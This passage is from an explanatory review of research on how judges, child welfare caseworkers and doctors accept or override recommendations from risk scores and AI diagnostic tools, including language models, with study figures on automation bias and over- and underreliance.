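| More "high risk" warnings | Falls, because the judge can act on only so many |
| More mistakes by the tool | Falls, because the judge loses trust |

Suppose a judge starts to follow a tool only once it covers more than 60% of cases. A trial that covers 50% would find no effect, and the court might abandon a tool that would have changed many decisions if it covered every case. The second and third effects can instead make a trial overstate the tool's influence. For example, a tool that flags few people during a trial may lose its influence when the court lowers the cutoff for a warning and the tool flags more people.

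These are models based on psychology, and nobody has yet measured how strong the effects are in a real court. The usual remedy in economics is to randomise twice, so that some judges see recommendations in a quarter of their cases, others in half and others in all, but this requires many judges.

A tool's influence on decisions can also change after a trial of the tool ends. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, notes that where risk assessments have reduced detention, the effect has faded, sometimes within months. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, concludes from a review of the research on courts that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

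### Caseworkers and child welfare scores

Studies of child welfare are more favorable to overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. A tool combines hundreds of facts from public records into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or more, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

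For a time, a technical fault fed wrong inputs to the tool, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when overriding it meant going to a supervisor.

The workers did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look at the same public records, which may have been enough to show that a score made no sense. However, the researchers compared decisions with the corrected score, not with what later happened to the children, and many of the wrong scores were only slightly off. The study shows that workers can notice when a tool has broken down, but not that they can improve on one that works.

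Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied the same tool in 2022. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that its recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistaken ones. A smaller racial gap does not prove that workers chose their overrides well, because random overrides would also narrow it. Suppose a tool recommends investigating 60% of Black families and 40% of white families. If workers reversed a random quarter of the recommendations, they would investigate 55% and 45%, halving the gap.

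Two randomised trials tested whether showing scores helps. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. There was no sign that racial gaps widened.

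The other trial, reported in *Better Together?* (2025), took place at a US child welfare agency. Access to the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children and may have reduced repeat allegations. Yet workers with the tool investigated fewer of the families it rated high-risk, and more of those it rated low-risk, than workers without it. The tool seems to have helped in some ways without increasing agreement with its ratings, so a county that judged it by the agreement rate would have considered it a failure.

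Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle, a pattern that an average override rate hides. Ignoring a middling score may be sensible if it provides little information about the family. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they often said the tool gave too much weight to a family's past.

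### Hiring and environmental enforcement

There is less evidence from other kinds of work, and it is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who more often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Analysts received their cases from either a manager or an algorithm, chosen at random. Replacing managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Suggested completion dates, which the researchers randomised separately, raised that share by about 4 points. The experiment involved no overrides, but it shows that managers' discretion can be worth keeping, and it suggests that software can do more good by advising people than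 by replacing them.

### Why the findings differ

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city and the judge in Dane County both overrode about half of their tools' strict recommendations and a little over a tenth of the lenient ones. Yet the algorithm appears to have done better than the judges in the mid-Atlantic city and worse than the judge in Dane County.

Part of the reason is what the judge is compared with. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 300 of 1,000 defendants, and a judge releases 100 of those 300, of whom 25 go on to misconduct. If a needless detention counts as much as a release that leads to misconduct, the judge made 75 good overrides and 25 bad ones, and did better than the tool's recommendations. But suppose that the tool, with a more lenient cutoff, would have recommended releasing a different 100 of the 300, of whom only 20 would have gone on to misconduct. Then the judge was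 right to release 100 more people, but chose them less well than the tool would have.

Ben-Michael and colleagues made the first comparison, and Angelova and colleagues made the second. In Dane County, the tool recommended bail in 36% of cases and the judge required it in about 25%, so the judge could outperform the tool just by being more lenient. A court in that position could adjust the tool's cutoff and then check whether the judge's overrides still help.

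The tool's quality also matters. In the mid-Atlantic city, the scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning program did. In Dane County, the share of people who missed court rose only modestly with the score, so overriding the tool had little downside. In Allegheny County, the overrides that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied were responses to incorrect scores.

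People can also add more to a decision when they have information the tool lacks. A call worker hears a description of what happened to the child, while the score comes from past records. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The judges had some facts the algorithm lacked, but only a few used them well.

No study has varied these three things separately, so nobody knows how much each contributes. They do suggest that overrides are most likely to help where people learn something important that the tool lacks, and where the tool is weak or may fail.

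### Overrides that leave no record

All these studies count an override when the final decision differs from the recommendation. Riley, who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, found that staff also change the recommendation before a judge sees it. In Virginia, an officer who formally overrides the tool has to give the court a written reason. The officer can also influence the score by how they fill in the form. One item depends on whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer thought informal work should count, whether or not the defendant paid taxes on it.

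This kind of change never appears in the override rate. It may correct a bad rule or introduce a bias, and nobody can check which without knowing what the officer was told. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) advises the county to clarify its procedures for overrides and monitor how they affect decisions.

To make such monitoring useful, an agency should store the original inputs, every later change to them, the recommendation and the final decision. It should also record who decided the case and how it was assigned to them. If cases are assigned roughly at random, the agency can compare staff with one another, as Angelova and colleagues did. If not, it can withhold the recommendation in a random share of cases, as Dane County did.

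## Check acceptance and override in medicine

Researchers who study doctors can often avoid the missing outcomes that hamper studies of courts. They take past cases with known diagnoses, give doctors an AI's advice on them, and count how often the doctors accept wrong advice and reject right advice. The drawback is that the doctors' answers don't affect any patient's health.

### Doctors who judge first

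In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini combined results from six diagnostic tasks. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and could then change their own. In most tasks, the researchers simulated the AI and decided in advance how often it would be right.

| Task | Participants | Cases | AI accuracy | Switched when the AI disagreed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
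|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 120 | 80% | 13% | 86% | 11% |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 12 | 78% | 44% | 21% | 12% |
| Heart tracings | 21 | 20 | 70% | 32% | 55% | 18% |
| Bowel videos: risk of bleeding | 274 over all three video tasks | 30 | 80% | 30% | 60% | 17% |
| Bowel videos: inflammation | | 30 | 80% | 26% | 67% | 15% |
| Bowel videos: severity of colitis | | 30 | 80% | 27% | 69% | 23% |

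The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published odds. They cover only disagreements in which either the participant or the AI was right at first.

Participants kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI, and in every task they rejected correct advice at a higher rate than they accepted wrong advice. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that underreliance was the bigger problem. They report an average accuracy gain of 2 percentage points in their abstract, but 3.5 in their pooled analysis. The gain ranged from 1 point on the knee scans to 9 on the spinal X-rays, though the X-ray figure comes from only 84 decisions.

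*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, but the groups it lists add up to 314 people and about 14,000 decisions. Its tasks, cases and numbers of participants match those in the table, so it is not separate evidence.

### Keeping one's own answer or following the AI

Both papers measure two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to give up a right answer for wrong advice, and self-anchoring bias is the tendency to keep a wrong answer against right advice. Each measure compares the odds of the mistake with the odds of the right response:

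automation bias = odds of giving up a right answer / odds of keeping it

self-anchoring bias = odds of keeping a wrong answer / odds of correcting it

The odds of a response are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number of other cases. Doctor A, the invented doctor with 100 patients, gave up six right answers because of wrong advice and kept nine, so the automation bias is (6/94)/(9/91), or 0.65. Doctor A also kept five wrong answers and corrected 20, so the self-anchoring bias is (5/95)/(20/80), or 0.21. A value above 1 means the mistake is more common than the right response.

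The radiologists who judged knee scans had a self-anchoring bias of 6.94, the highest of any group. But anyone who keeps their own answer 87% of the time, whatever the advice, will score nearly 7 on self-anchoring and close to zero on automation bias. These radiologists seem to have done something like this, since the table shows that they accepted 14% of right advice and 11% of wrong advice. The orthopaedists were much better at telling right advice from wrong on the spinal X-rays, where they accepted 79% of right advice and 12% of wrong advice.

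Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to make the knee radiologists more aware of what AI can do. The campaign would probably lead them to accept more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect. Their accuracy would improve little, because the AI was right 80% of the time and they were right 79% of the time without it.

Cabitza and colleagues also report that participants relied on the AI appropriately in only 28% of cases, but this figure understates how well they did. When the participant and the AI are both right from the start, the score counts the case as a success only if the participant becomes more confident, so a doctor who is right and already certain lowers the score. The two papers also give very different scores for the heart tracings, 17% and 52%, although they describe the same formula.

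Less confident and less experienced people were more open to advice. Novices changed their reading of a heart tracing in about a quarter of cases after seeing the AI's diagnosis, while experts did so in less than a tenth. Among the radiologists who were least confident about the knee scans, every switch to the AI's answer was right when the AI showed only a diagnosis, but half were right when it also highlighted parts of the scan. Few radiologists were in this group, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

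### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

The AI for knee scans was hardly more accurate than the radiologists, so it couldn't help them much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested a stronger AI, which was more accurate than 78% of the 227 professional radiologists in their experiment. The radiologists examined chest X-rays of past patients with no other information, with the AI's probability for each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some saw the AI's predictions along with the X-ray, and others judged the X-ray first and then saw the predictions.

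Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. The radiologists in the experiment gave probabilities, so the results show how far advice shifted their estimates but not how often the radiologists accepted or rejected it.

The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the radiologists moved their own estimates towards them. Confident predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy, and uncertain ones reduced it. The predictions also made radiologists who were unsure more accurate and those who were confident less accurate.

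Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both were based partly on the same X-ray, so they counted some evidence twice. For example, if half of all similar patients have pneumonia and the same shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to estimate the chance at 60%, treating the two estimates as independent would wrongly raise it to 69% (odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25).

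In their model, advice can make decisions worse only when people make the second mistake. Someone who makes only the first still benefits from the advice, because they move part of the way towards useful information.

They then calculated who should diagnose each patient, taking into account the cost of the radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who didn't see its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment, many more patients should go to a radiologist with the AI's help. So the argument for assigning each patient to either the AI or a radiologist alone depends on radiologists combining the two incorrectly, a mistake that training might reduce.

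### Wrong suggestions and experience

The radiologists in the knee-scan study rarely followed wrong advice, but those in a study of mammograms often did. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

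| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The mammogram readers may have followed the advice more than the knee radiologists did partly because they had the suggestion while they read the image, and because the first ten suggestions gave them good reason to trust the system.

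The table compares different mammograms, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, adds that the figures can't be applied directly to clinical practice because the AI was simulated.

Wrong advice can also affect what doctors look at. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an AuntMinnie article, describes another experiment, in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. In those cases, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which left them with less evidence for overriding the AI.

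Studies in other fields of medicine found similar effects. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosing autism were right 62.5% of the time when the advice was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice led to lower accuracy than no advice. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

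Feiyang Yu and colleagues examined radiologists' specialty, years of practice and earlier use of AI, and Axis Imaging News reports that the same kind of assistance affected radiologists differently. An average result from another hospital may therefore be a poor guide to how a particular doctor will use a tool.

### Advice from language models

A language model can give a doctor several possible diagnoses, reasons for each and a list of next steps, so the doctor can accept some of its advice and reject the rest. Many trials score the whole answer against a list of points that experts consider important, so they don't report how often doctors accepted or rejected particular pieces of advice.

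The best-known early trial is by Goh and colleagues (2024). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, and half of them could consult GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues on treatment decisions, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores, but *AI Consilium* notes that physicians using it did not automatically outperform the model alone.

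The first result may have arisen because the doctors didn't know how to question the model. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, point out where they disagreed and criticise both. They tested it on 70 US doctors, using the same cases as the first trial.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
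| Doctor judges first, then sees the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The new design clearly helped, but the doctors still did no better than the AI alone. Among doctors who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw it and fell in 8%.

The order also changed the AI's answers. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when the doctor went first and the AI could see the doctor's answer. Agreement from a model that has seen the doctor's answer is therefore weak evidence that the doctor is right, and a hospital that wants an independent second opinion should hide that answer from the model.

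### Citations and false support

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted how often physicians accepted and rejected a language model's answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the model's answers with passages from medical sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the model than without it.

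Physicians accepted the model's advice in 64% of the cases where they were wrong and the model was right. They gave up the right answer in 35% of the cases where they were right and the model was wrong. Both rates depended strongly on whether the physician thought at least one passage supported the model's answer.

| Physician's opinion of the passages | Accepted right advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice |
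|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians were good at rejecting wrong advice when the passages didn't seem to support it. When a passage did seem to support the advice, they could hardly tell right from wrong, with a *d′* of about 0.3, compared with 1.0 when it didn't. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct.

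The second column rests on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the passages at random, so the questions with misleading passages may simply have been harder. Still, the result suggests that if hospitals add citations to win over sceptical doctors, those doctors may accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that doctors often distrust language models because the models don't show the evidence behind their conclusions.

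### Trials with planted errors

Language models made few errors in some of these trials, which makes it hard to measure how doctors respond to errors. Researchers can plant them instead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

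| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% |

Despite the physicians' training, the reasoning score after adjustment was 14 points lower in the group with errors. Half of the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

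But the physicians also caught or avoided many of the errors. On the same assumption, they chose the right diagnosis in roughly 54–62% of the cases with errors. Some may have avoided the errors by never reading them, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial that tried to make physicians more alert to such errors. In it, 72 physicians with AI training could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of assessments by three other language models. The physicians who saw this information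 scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The ratings may help less with a model's natural mistakes, because other models can probably spot an error a researcher inserted more easily than one they would have made themselves. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped.

### Should doctors keep the right to override?

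If a model alone does better than doctors who use it, the doctors' changes to its advice are lowering the average result. The dermatology experiment shows this most directly. Its figures imply that the model was right on 644 of the 736 questions and the doctors' final answers were right on 608, so the doctors would have given 36 more right answers by always accepting the model's advice.

This problem grows as models improve. Suppose a doctor is right about 85% of patients and a model about 97% on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. Among 1,000 patients, they will disagree about 171, and the doctor will be right about only 26 of those. Overriding is worthwhile only if the doctor can recognise at least some of those 26 without also overriding the model on many of the other 145. Models already outperform doctors by a wide margin on some hard cases. Medical Economics describes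 a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of them.

The main reply is that a doctor may know something the model doesn't. Trials with written cases can hardly test this, because the doctor and the model read the same text. In practice, the doctor may have seen the patient struggle to climb onto the examination table. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment supports the reply, because radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI lacked.

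The same experiment shows that having extra information is not enough, because the radiologists combined it badly with the AI's prediction. A doctor can sometimes avoid this problem by giving the extra information to the model and asking again, but not if the doctor can't put it into words or doesn't realise it is important. As models gain access to more of the record, the doctor's advantage will probably come increasingly from examining and talking to the patient.

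Doctors can also add to advice without rejecting any of it. A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility with 101 US generalist physicians. Each wrote treatment plans for six cases based on real requests for a specialist's opinion. They did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. A program then scored the plans against specialists' lists of steps that would help or harm each patient.

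Physicians with access to AI wrote better plans than those without it, but their plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. They often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice, because the physicians and the model had left out different things. Across the models that Wu and colleagues tested, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions.

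The program counted a step as missing if the physician didn't write it down, even if most doctors would take it for granted. Some of the apparent underreliance may therefore come from physicians writing briefly. The result still suggests that doctors reviewing a treatment plan should look for omissions as well as errors.

A hospital could continue to let doctors override the model but ask them to record which fact, if any, they think it lacked. It could then compare these overrides with those where the doctor only read the same evidence differently. If overrides based on a missing fact usually turn out well and the others usually turn out badly, the hospital would have a reason to restrict the others. Doctors would need to know that giving a reason won't count against them.

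Letting doctors override a model also protects patients when the model fails unexpectedly. The planted-error trial suggests that this protection is real but incomplete, so a hospital with no other safeguard should expect many errors to get through.

### Test cases and real practice

Errors were common in the trials that planted them, affecting three of six written cases and 12 of 40 mammograms. This could make doctors' reliance on AI look either better or worse than it is in ordinary work. A doctor whose model is wrong once in 50 cases has fewer chances to be misled but may also check less carefully, and Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can therefore make errors harder to notice.

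The simulated AI in several of the diagnostic tasks may also have made mistakes where a real classifier would not, which would give doctors less of a pattern to learn.

Most trials of language models also gave doctors a finished case description. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested suggestions given while the doctor was still talking to a simulated patient, which is closer to practice. Unlike advice on a written case, advice at that stage can influence which questions the doctor asks, and so which facts the doctor has when deciding whether to override it.

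Doctors at work can also ignore a tool altogether, as radiologists did in two of the three hospital departments that Lebovitz and colleagues studied. Even in Wu and colleagues' trial, some physicians with access to the AI never used it, and those who did sent it fewer than two messages per case on average. The benefit for patients depends on how often doctors consult the tool and what they do with its advice. None of the experiments described here measured whether patients became healthier.
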